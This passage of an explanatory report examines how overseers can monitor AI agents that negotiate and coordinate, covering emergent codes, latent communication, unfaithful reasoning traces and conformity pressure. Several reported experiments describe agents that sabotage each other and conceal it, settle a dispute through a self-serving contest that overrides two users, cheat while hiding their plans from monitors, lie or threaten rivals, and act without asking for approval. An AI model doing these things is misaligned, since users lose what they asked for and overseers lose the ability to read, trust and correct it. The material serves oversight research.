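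Using a different model for the replacement helps to separate collusion from similarity. Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name. Some of the prices that match to the penny might do so for a similar reason. If prices still settle at 14 with a different company's model in the market, similarity is a less likely explanation. Customers overpay either way, but the remedies differ. A marketplace could encourage a mix of models if the cause is similarity, or delay or hide the public price list if sellers are reacting to each other. It could test the second remedy in another rerun.

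Like the test for hidden codes, reruns require access to other people's agents. Without that access, an investigator has to wait for one seller to change its software and compare prices before and after, as researchers have done with German petrol stations. Outcome tests also don't identify a culprit. An index of 0.67 gives an investigator good reason to look further, but no message to present as evidence in court.

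### What laboratory markets leave out

None of these experiments can establish how common collusion or bad bargaining is outside the laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies of pricing agents have identical or nearly identical agents compete in highly simplified markets. It adds that real deployments of language models for pricing are too recent to have produced large-scale public data. In practice, sellers have different costs and use different models, and new competitors can enter when prices are high. Any of these conditions could disrupt the pattern Anthropic found.

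The bargaining experiments may have the opposite bias, making agents look safer than they are. The traders in Project Deal were colleagues with $100 of their employer's money, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Inject+Voss came from a contest that offered little more than recognition and free training. A company that negotiates thousands of contracts has far more reason to attack the other side's agent.

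Most of the bargaining also consisted of single encounters, which can't show whether a supplier that loses badly to a stronger agent this year would refuse to deal next year or buy a better agent. The experiments provided little evidence about overseers either. Project Deal deliberately kept people out until the end, so we can't learn from it how many bad deals an attentive manager would have stopped, or how long that manager would have stayed attentive.

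Speed hardly mattered in Project Deal. The software chose agents at random to take the next turn, so no agent could win a sale by answering first.

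## Experiments on languages that people cannot read

The agents in Project Deal haggled in English because Claude had learned to write from human text. Nothing in the market rewarded them for using English, which matters when developers train agents on the deals they make. Suppose two agents practise selling vans to each other millions of times, and after each sale the training software adjusts both according to what they earned. If an odd string of words happens to come before a good deal, the software makes one agent slightly more likely to write it and the other slightly more likely to respond as it did. The process doesn't check whether a person could follow the conversation. Over enough sales, words can lose their ordinary meanings and take on ones that only these two agents share.

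### The Facebook negotiation bots

Researchers at Facebook ran into this problem in 2017. For *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), they collected 5,808 negotiations in which pairs of people divided up a few books, hats and balls. Neither person knew how much the other valued each item. They trained a small neural network to imitate these conversations, and it wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then had it practise against a copy of itself and reinforced whatever had led to high scores.

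When the researchers updated both copies of the agent, the language drifted away from English. To prevent this, they froze one copy, so the agent in training always faced a partner that had learned only from human conversations. They also made one update that trained the agent on those conversations again after every four updates that rewarded a high score.

The researchers adjusted the experiment and carried on with it, because they wanted agents that could bargain with people. But many headlines that summer announced that Facebook had shut down an AI because it had invented its own language. The articles often printed a snippet in which one bot wrote "balls have zero to me to me to me" and kept going. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, objected publicly that changing an experiment's settings is not the same as shutting down an AI. The drifted text may not even have been a language. The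 paper doesn't report how well the drifting agents bargained or whether their phrases had consistent meanings, so the repetition could have been a way of expressing quantities or just damage from the training.

Training the agents against a frozen partner, which kept them in English, probably made them worse at reaching deals with people. A frozen partner never learns to walk away from a stubborn opponent, so the trained agents often just rephrased the same demand, which worked better on the frozen copy than on people. The most aggressive version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, reached a deal with people 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the version that only imitated people.

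### Which agents develop a code

Agents don't always develop a code when they have the chance. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), pairs of agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with each agent knowing only its own values for the items. The agents could exchange proposals, which became binding if accepted, or strings of symbols, which had no initial meaning and were never binding. Self-interested agents were rewarded only for their own score, while cooperative agents were rewarded for the pair's combined score.

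Self-interested pairs achieved 75% of the best possible joint score with only the symbols, about the same as the 77% they achieved without communication. Most of their messages were one symbol repeated. When they could also exchange proposals, they reached 87%. Cooperative pairs reached 99% with only the symbols, compared with 95% without communication.

This fits what game theorists expect of cheap talk. The seller's agent has little reason to be truthful about the lowest price it would accept, so the buyer's agent has little reason to learn what its symbols mean. An overseer should therefore worry less about a code between the courier firm's agent and the seller's agent than about one between the agents of two suppliers that both want high prices.

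However, the agents in this experiment had no memory of earlier games, so they couldn't punish a partner that had misled them. Cao and colleagues suspect that repeated games would make symbols more believable, and real suppliers do meet the same buyers and rivals many times.

Agents can also develop signals without sharing rewards, as long as their interests overlap enough. *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network* (2017) describes a 1999 experiment in which four agents at a time had to choose paths without colliding. Each agent was rewarded only for its own safe passage. Before choosing, they had three chances to exchange signals, which no one had designed. After training, they all got through in every combination.

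The codes that do emerge look little like human language. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) tested this with a guessing game in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*. One agent saw an object with a colour, a shape and a line style, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible objects. The other agent had to find out two of the three attributes by exchanging symbols with the first over two rounds.

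When both agents had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It used pairs of symbols as codes for whole objects, and some objects had more than one code. A person who had worked out the code for a red triangle would therefore have learned nothing about how to say "red". The agents played almost perfectly on the objects they had trained with but succeeded only 25.6% of the time on new ones, which had no code.

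Even when the answering agent had just 12 symbols, one for each attribute value, the same symbol still meant different things in different rounds and for different questions. The code became readable only when the researchers cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Two rounds of four symbols allow 16 answers, exactly the number of possible pairs of values, so the agents had no room for a more complicated scheme, whereas English gives negotiating agents far more room.

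### Four kinds of unreadable exchange

A transcript that a person can't read may be anything from a harmless file format to a record that nobody can decode. An overseer needs different things in each case:

| Kind of exchange | What the overseer needs | What the overseer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Published machine format | The published decoder | The exact text |
| Compressed shorthand | The context, and some guesswork | Most of the meaning, with mistakes on unusual terms |
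| Learned code | Many messages, each paired with the facts behind it | The facts the overseer tests for, with a measurable error rate |
| Latent communication | The stored internal states and access to the models | Answers to specific questions, with no original text to check them against |

The best-known machine format is probably Gibberlink, which Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built at a London hackathon in February 2025. In their demonstration, an agent phones a hotel about a wedding, another agent answers, and they switch from speech to chirps once they establish that both are AI. The developers had programmed the switch, and the chirps came from ggwave, an open-source program that turns text into tones. The exchange looked like a secret language to many viewers, though anyone with a recording and the same program can recover every word.

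Gibberlink transmits 8 to 16 bytes a second, which isn't especially fast, since a person speaking 150 words a minute gets through about 15 characters a second. The main saving is that neither side has to generate or recognise speech. A requirement to publish the decoder and keep the decoded text would be enough, and banning such formats because they sound alarming would achieve little.

Shorthand comes from agents that write mainly for themselves. In September 2026, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on puzzle games, published notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had made during a game. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces one that begins "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". The note records the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to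 keep. The model therefore gains nothing by writing them for anyone else.

A person who knows the game can make sense of that note. In a negotiation, an auditor would tend to misread the terms that are hardest to guess. If the courier firm's agent wrote "10.3k Fri, 10.6 o/w, −150 tyres", the auditor would easily work out that the price is $10,300 for collection by Friday and $10,600 otherwise. But the last item could mean $150 off because the tyres are worn, or $150 off if the seller keeps the winter tyres. The auditor can ask the agent to expand the note, but the agent may give a plausible explanation instead of the original meaning.

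When agents have learned their own code, the overseer can train a program to predict their private information from their messages. Cao and colleagues trained such a program for their cooperative pairs. It correctly identified 81% of the second agent's item values, compared with 20% by chance, but only 26% of the first agent's. The pairs had settled into roles where the second agent revealed its values and the first one listened.

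The researchers could train this program because they had generated the private values themselves. A marketplace operator usually doesn't know the sellers' real limits, which is the same obstacle that prevents an auditor from measuring leaks. The program may also have to be retrained for each pair of agents, because when one agent trained with several partners, the patterns of symbols it exchanged with each were only weakly correlated.

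### Passing internal states instead of text

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and they lose some information whenever they turn those numbers into words. Latent communication skips that step. This saves the time it takes to write and reread text, and several experiments in 2025 found that it also improved accuracy.

Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model partway through its computation, mixed in numbers from the same stage of another model, and let it continue. This improved results by up to 27% over communication in text and took less than a quarter of the computation. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model could use. The cache is the set of numbers that a model stores as it reads so that it doesn't have to process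 the same text again. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than when the models exchanged text, and communication was twice as fast.

The largest speed gain came from a method that needed no extra training. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents do their intermediate thinking in internal states and pass their caches to the next agent. The system was up to 14.6% more accurate than one that used text, and it ran about four times as fast.

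In all three experiments, agents worked together on problems such as mathematics questions or coordination games, rather than bargaining against each other. Rivals would have good reason to avoid this kind of exchange. If the courier firm's agent handed over its whole cache, it would also hand over a representation of its instructions, including the $11,000 limit. The seller's agent would take a risk by accepting the cache, because a filter that checks text for malicious instructions wouldn't work on it. Latent communication is therefore more likely to appear first among one company's own agents, or among suppliers that trust each other more than they trust the buyer.

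Just keeping a log would take a lot of storage. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from the protocol experiments described earlier, normally uses about 131 kilobytes of cache for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A 60-word message of 80 tokens would take up around 10 megabytes, compared with a few hundred bytes as text. A platform with a million negotiations a day, at 20 messages each, would need to store about 210 terabytes daily.

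Researchers have made some progress in turning internal states into text. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) matches an agent's coded message with the human phrase that would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the situation. This is a sensible definition of translation, but it works only if people have a phrase for what the message means. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions in English about another model's internal states. The trained model could sometimes reveal things that the other model had learned in training but hadn't written down.

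An overseer could ask such a program whether a cache contains the courier firm's price limit. If the answer is no, the limit may be absent or the program may have missed it, and the overseer has no original sentence to check the answer against. The overseer can at least measure the program's error rate on caches with known contents. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor (2026) judges that the more advanced methods for reading internal states are useful in experimental audits but not yet mature enough for broad use where safety depends on them.

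### What it costs to keep messages readable

A marketplace or regulator could require agents to stay readable. A fixed message format is the easiest requirement to check, and its main drawback is that it excludes trades that don't fit the format. It also doesn't stop agents from giving the permitted messages a second meaning. When Cao and colleagues let cooperative agents exchange only proposals, and every game could last the full ten turns, the agents slowly learned to use early proposals to signal their values. When games ended at random after four to ten turns, the agents did slightly worse than pairs that didn't communicate at all. A marketplace could therefore reduce signalling by limiting the number of offers, but honest agents would also have fewer chances to find a good trade.

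Developers can instead penalise an agent during training for moving away from human language. In a common version of this, the training software maximises

E[r] − β · D(π‖π₀)

Here E[r] is the average reward, π is the probability of each message the agent might write in a given situation, and π₀ is the probability that a model of human writing gives to the same message. D is the same divergence that limits the detection of hidden messages, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the natural probability of each message x by a factor that depends on its reward:

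π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

The penalty therefore discourages drift without preventing it. Suppose people would use some phrase once in 10,000 messages, but the agent gets more reward for it than for any ordinary phrase. If the extra reward is five times β, the agent will use the phrase in about 1.5% of messages, and if it is ten times β, in 69%.

A code made of ordinary English incurs an even smaller penalty. If two greetings are equally natural, an agent can use one when its principal is desperate and the other when it isn't. Each message incurs a penalty of β × ln 2, or about 0.69β, so the agent gains if the signal raises its reward by more than that. A developer can raise β to prevent this, but that also holds the agent closer to human habits, including giving in too easily, which Lewis and colleagues were trying to train away.

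A third option is to let agents communicate however they like but require a translation for the log. If the receiving agent gets only the translation, the log is accurate, but the agents are back to communicating in text and lose most of the gains in speed and accuracy. If it gets the original message, the translation is a summary that nobody has to act on, and it could leave out important information.

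An auditor can test a translation by replaying the negotiation with the translation in place of the original. If the seller's agent accepts $10,300 after the original message but holds out for $10,900 after the translation, the translation has probably left something out. The auditor needs access to the receiving agent and has to repeat the test several times. Even if the agent responds to both versions with the same price, the translation may have lost other information.

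A ban on latent channels is the bluntest requirement. Between companies it should be fairly easy to enforce, because a marketplace can refuse to carry anything except short text messages. An agent could write out a cache as digits, but ten megabytes of digits would be easy to detect. Within a company, an inspector would have to examine how the software connects the agents. The company could also replace two agents with one larger model that does the same work internally, which would comply with the ban and leave inspectors even less to read.

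If latent exchange makes a team of agents four times as fast, a company that bans it may lose business to rivals that don't. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues for rules, if necessary, to avoid this kind of race to the bottom among AI developers. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, goes further, arguing that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. A strict version of that principle would rule out almost any faster format that was harder to read, so somebody would still have to decide which negotiations are important enough to justify the delay.

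### Readable messages with false reasons

These rules all concern the form of a message, but an agent can mislead even in good English. In one of the conversations that Lewis and colleagues published, an agent valued two hats at five points each and placed no value on four books and a ball. It first asked for both the books and the hats. When the person refused, it gave up the books as if making a concession and got both hats, for a perfect score. Nobody had programmed this tactic. A reviewer who read the conversation would see an ordinary compromise, and would need to know the agent's private values to see that it had given up nothing it valued.

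An agent's reasoning trace might reveal the tactic, but traces can also omit the real reason for a decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) describes an experiment that added hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. These are old models, but the result shows why a fluent explanation isn't enough evidence of how an agent reached its price.

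Penalising bad reasons during training can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model when its trace revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong pressure, the model stopped writing down such plans but often kept cheating. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), supervising each step of a model's reasoning might make the model safer, but it may require training on the trace and so make it less useful for monitoring.

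A rule that every offer must come with an acceptable reason would create the same pressure. Developers would train agents to pass the check, and the agents would become good at producing acceptable reasons. An auditor would learn more by changing the facts and seeing whether the offer changes. If the seller's agent says it can't go below $10,600 because the tyres are new, the auditor can rerun the negotiation with old tyres. If the agent still refuses to go below $10,600, the tyres probably weren't the reason. With this test, the auditor doesn't have to trust anything the agent writes about itself.

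### Why readable reasoning may not last

Despite these faults, traces are worth preserving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. But models produce readable traces largely because of how developers currently build them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by people from most of the leading AI companies, describes the opportunity to monitor reasoning as fragile.

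In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on how long people might still be able to oversee AI systems. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on conditions that are likely to weaken unless somebody intervenes. Today's systems are easier to oversee because they store their memories and communicate with other systems in text. Later systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep changing their own weights while in use. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal states will replace the current ones, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. If they did, people could not read each agent's own reasoning even if latent channels between agents were banned.

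By December, the institute had test results from newer models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Among other things, they measure how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, based on how long a strong competition student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while no model the researchers had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技 (Phoenix Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

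That is a much larger jump than earlier measurements suggested. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve 3.5-minute problems half the time without writing out its reasoning, and that this limit was doubling every nine months. On that trend, a model released in September 2026 would have reached about 7 minutes, and models would not have reached 40 minutes until mid-2028.

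The figure for Astra is uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and estimated that it is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra's limit was hard to find because it had solved nearly everything in the test. When the researchers left out the tasks on which performance no longer varied, the estimate fell to 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low. Their median forecast had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028, so even the lower estimate exceeds that figure.

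Astra's design may be part of the explanation. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* points to recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes its internal states through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so that it can do more thinking per word. Astra uses only a little of this, and OpenAI believes that the harm to monitoring so far is minimal. After Greenblatt called Astra's ability to do hard mathematics "entirely in its head" extremely concerning, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as TNW (2026) reports.

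A person might spend ten minutes choosing an opening offer, a target and a fallback when buying a van. If a model can plan silently about as well as it can do mathematics silently, it could settle its whole strategy before the trace begins. The trace might then contain a few true, sensible remarks about mileage and collection dates, and nothing about how the agent chose its price. However, bargaining is different from mathematics, and a model that can solve a problem without written working may still write it out.

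Firms can recover some legibility by having agents reason at greater length. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are generally easier to monitor. A firm can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar performance with more reasoning to read. This raises the computing bill and probably slows the agent. The delay would hardly matter to the courier firm when buying a van, but it would be too long for an agent bidding in an auction that lasts milliseconds.

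The same research found that training that rewards results had not materially reduced monitorability in 2025 frontier models. The UK AISI results are a year newer, so a firm shouldn't assume that this still holds. UK AISI also warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. For example, a supplier's update might halve the length of an agent's traces, and the firm could easily mistake that for greater efficiency. To check whether oversight has suffered, the firm could run the old and new versions through the same practice negotiations and see whether a reviewer can still predict each offer from the trace before it.

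## Experiments in which one agent persuades or restrains another

Reading an agent's reasoning helps only if someone can act on it in time. When agents negotiate faster than people can follow, that will often have to be another agent, either one meant to restrain the first or the one on the other side of the deal. Researchers have begun to test what agents do when they obstruct each other, and how easily one agent can persuade another to abandon a correct view.

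### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic's August 2026 report, which described its pricing game, also covers an experiment with instructions that couldn't all be carried out. The researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a piece of server software, each in a different programming language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each agent worked on its own virtual machine, could change the shared server, and didn't know at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

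All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other by cutting off access and interfering with programs, and sometimes disguised what they had done.

Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one agent gave up, every agent accepted a truce, or the agents hadn't settled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 out of 120) ended in a truce. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled.

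The 98% describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly. If the agents had been competing for a supplier's last delivery slot, one might have done the damage before backing down.

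The figure also doesn't measure how often agents will fight in practice. The researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full administrative control, and the commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that these two conditions rarely coincide in normal use. Anthropic says behaviour it had seen in a real deployment inspired the design. But all three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may make a truce easier because each can guess how the others think. Agents from rival companies might take longer to realise that nobody meant harm.

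### A truce that failed two users

In many of the successful runs, the agents left notes apologising for what they had done, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents decided the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language performed best. The Go and TypeScript agents then conceded the codebase to the Rust agent, abandoning what their users had asked for.

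In its reasoning trace, the Rust agent proposed that everyone agree on an "objective, verifiable criterion", predicted that Rust would probably come out ahead, and called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled". One trace contained a reminder not to be "seen as metric shopping". Rust programs tend to run fast, so a performance test favours Rust while looking neutral. If the agents had compared how easily the users' engineers could maintain the code, another language might have won.

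Any settlement that picked one language would have disappointed two of the three users, even if a person had imposed it. But the contest also denied them any say in what the choice should depend on. The user who asked for Go may have done so because the whole team knows Go, and that reason never came up. *The Agents Called a Truce* calls the result a failure of delegation and argues that the agents doing the work shouldn't also decide whether they have done what the user wanted.

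That seems right unless the principals have agreed on a tie-breaker in advance. Suppose the courier firm's fleet agent has orders to buy an electric van, while its finance agent has orders to buy the cheapest van. If the firm has told both agents that lifetime cost settles any conflict, they can compare costs and carry on. If it hasn't, and the agents choose to compare purchase prices, the finance agent will win a dispute that its manager might have decided the other way. Without an agreed tie-breaker, the agents should stop and ask, even though it takes longer.

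A reviewer who read only the messages would have seen a sensible proposal, two agreements, a measurement and two gracious concessions. Only the trace shows that the proposer picked a test it expected to win, and a model that does more of its planning without writing it down might leave no such evidence. Even without the trace, the overseer could find out that two users lost by comparing the outcome with each agent's original instructions, and a program could do that after every truce. To check the test itself, the overseer could score the same three versions on other reasonable measures and see whether the winner changes.

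### How easily agents are talked round

Anthropic also tested whether agents notice that someone is lying to them. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. Each scout described part of the situation, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the researchers didn't tell the listener that any scout might lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

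The overlap made this test easier than most negotiations, because a false report eventually contradicted an honest one. When the seller's agent writes that another buyer is coming at four, the courier firm's agent usually has no other source to check the claim against.

In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring and property buying. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. In 400 runs per model, Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Either the agents with the decisive facts didn't press them, or the others didn't give them enough weight.

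A restraining agent will often be in the same position. It may be the only agent that has seen the principal's limit, while the negotiating agents all agree that the deal is fine.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) made the largest measurements of this kind of pressure in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*. They asked 23 open-weight models questions from three standard tests, then asked them again after telling each model what several other models had supposedly answered. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the wrong one.

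| What the other models said | General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | Hard science, multiple choice (GPQA) | Short factual questions (SimpleQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Most agreed on a wrong answer and one gave the right one | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four agreed on a wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four agreed and said they were certain | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
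| Four agreed and gave a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But even among MMLU answers that a model had kept when one peer contradicted it, the model changed 14.7% when four peers contradicted it.

Claiming certainty made the peers less persuasive, and giving a reason made them slightly more so. A seller's agent that is trying to mislead would therefore do better to give a plausible reason than to insist, which also makes its messages harder for a reviewer to spot. Larger models were no harder to sway than smaller ones. Models gave way most on questions they couldn't check for themselves, and on SimpleQA they gave way more often when the answer was a number (77.5%) than when it was a person's name (59.8%). This is a problem for bargaining, which is mostly about numbers. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) summarises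 research that found models are also prone to anchoring, in which an answer drifts towards a number the model has already seen. A high opening price might therefore affect both the buyer's agent and a restraining agent that reads the conversation.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading when all of them started out wrong. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models that started with one wrong answer switched to a different wrong answer in 56.8% of cases when their peers all agreed on it. A manager who saw five agents report the same market price for a van might take that as confirmation, even though the agents could have started with five different wrong prices.

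Hussain and Nielbo tested models with at most 70 billion parameters. The strongest agents today are probably harder to mislead, as the scout and group experiments suggest, though even Mythos 5 groups failed about 15% of the time.

### Why stubbornness is not enough

A restraining agent that never changes its mind would be easy to make but could not accept a correction. Suppose the agent blocks a courier firm's purchase of a van at $11,400 because the firm's limit is $11,000, and the seller's agent replies that $500 of that is a refundable deposit. If that is true, the van costs $10,900 and the block is a mistake. But if the restraining agent gives way whenever a seller mentions a deposit, sellers will learn to mention one even when it doesn't exist.

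Hussain and Nielbo measured a model's resistance, the share of correct answers it keeps under pressure from wrong peers, and its receptivity, the share of wrong answers it corrects when its peers are right. They tested five instructions that still required an immediate answer, and those that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity. The strongest published instruction raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points and lowered receptivity by 15.3.

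If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, that trade is worthwhile only when wrong peers challenge the agent's correct answers about twice as often as right peers challenge its wrong ones. That may well happen with a counterparty that benefits from misleading the agent. Among a company's own agents, which mostly work toward completing the task, the instruction would probably do more harm than good.

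Asking the models to reason before answering was a partial exception. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on MMLU subjects where they could reliably work out the answer themselves, but on the other two tests it improved one at the expense of the other, like the rest. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* similarly found that general instructions to reason didn't reliably help models separate good corrections from bad ones. Reasoning seems to help when it gives the model evidence independent of its peers.

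A restraining agent should therefore have as many ways as possible to check claims itself, so that the decision depends much less on how persuasive the seller's agent is. It can look for the deposit in the seller's signed checkout, and should trust what it finds there over any argument about the deposit. If it can't check a claim, such as that the tyres are new, it can hold the deal until the seller provides an inspection report.

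Training an agent to resist manipulation can have side effects. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training together with training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. A developer that trains a restraining agent to resist manipulation should check afterwards how it treats honest counterparties.

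A restraining agent can also help other agents resist a wrong majority. As the table shows, models followed the majority less often when one peer gave the right answer. The rate fell by 7.5 points on MMLU and about 16 on SimpleQA. Hussain and Nielbo attribute this to what the dissenter said rather than to the break in unanimity. A restraining agent that writes "the limit is $11,000" may therefore do more good than one that only objects to the deal.

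### Crises in which waiting looks dangerous

Military simulations offer some evidence of how agents respond when the other side pushes back. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight agents, all running on the same language model, play the leaders of fictional nations. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons.

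Those models are long out of date, but Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found similar problems when newer ones played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. A model told to play a national leader may be imitating how leaders behave in fiction, so these results don't transfer directly to van sales. But they are a reason to test whether a restraining agent that threatens a penalty makes the other agent comply or resist more.

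Payne also cites research suggesting that automated systems can make nuclear threats more credible because they reduce human control. Firms might similarly give up their power to intervene in order to bargain better, which would weaken oversight. The courier firm may hold out for a better price if the seller's manager can overrule the seller's agent, so "no less than $10,600" is more convincing when the manager can't.

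An agent may also act without consulting people because the other side might do the same. An early version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) illustrates this with two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act immediately or wait for approval. If both wait, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2.

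Both systems do best if they both wait, and neither has a reason to act if it expects the other to wait. But suppose the first system thinks the other will act with probability p and otherwise wait. Its expected payoff is 4 − p from acting and 6 − 4p from waiting, so it should act if p is above two-thirds. The payoffs are invented, but they show that a system that is willing to ask permission may still not ask, purely because it distrusts the other.

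A cooling-off rule that stopped both systems from acting for an hour would remove the danger of waiting. The rule has to bind both sides, and each has to believe that it binds the other. A country that adopted it alone would get a payoff of 2 instead of 3 whenever the other acted. A marketplace operator could enforce such a pause for everyone, but in an open environment each firm would have to trust its counterparty to pause.

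A mediator with the title but no power probably won't help. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. In one version of the experiment, it named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent, which made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that the chief executive couldn't cancel work or control budgets. In the fight over the server, a mediator would have needed the power to freeze it until the three users had decided.

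An AI mediator between people has done better. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft joint statements for groups that disagreed about political questions, then revise them in response to the participants' criticisms. The participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Here the people affected judged the result themselves, whereas the three users of the server never saw the terms of the truce.

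### When each agent accepts correction but the group doesn't

Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people oversee, correct or stop it. In the final version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues show that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a whole, even when they all serve the same manager.

They start with a single agent that can act, shut down or ask a person. If the agent is unsure whether its plan is any good, asking is attractive because the person can veto a bad plan. But people make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough will prefer to act. If the agent expects its plan to be worth μ, with an uncertainty of σ, it prefers to ask as long as

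|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

β measures how erratically the person decides. With σ and β both at 1, the agent asks the person when it expects a gain or loss of at most 0.5.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a single manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so each campaign affects the return on the other. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. Each would ask the manager first if the other agent were switched off. The table shows what they expect when both are active, with agent 1's figure first.

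| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both ask, both expect to do well. But agent 1 can get slightly more by launching without permission (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03), and neither has a reason to change its choice. Agent 1 launches because, if it asked, the manager might run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money.

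The example doesn't depend much on the expected gain being 0.48, close to the threshold of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues derive a condition for launching together to be stable, and any expected gain and loss between 0.3 and 0.5 meet it. In this range, each agent would ask if it were alone. The researchers report the same problem with many other ways of combining the two results.

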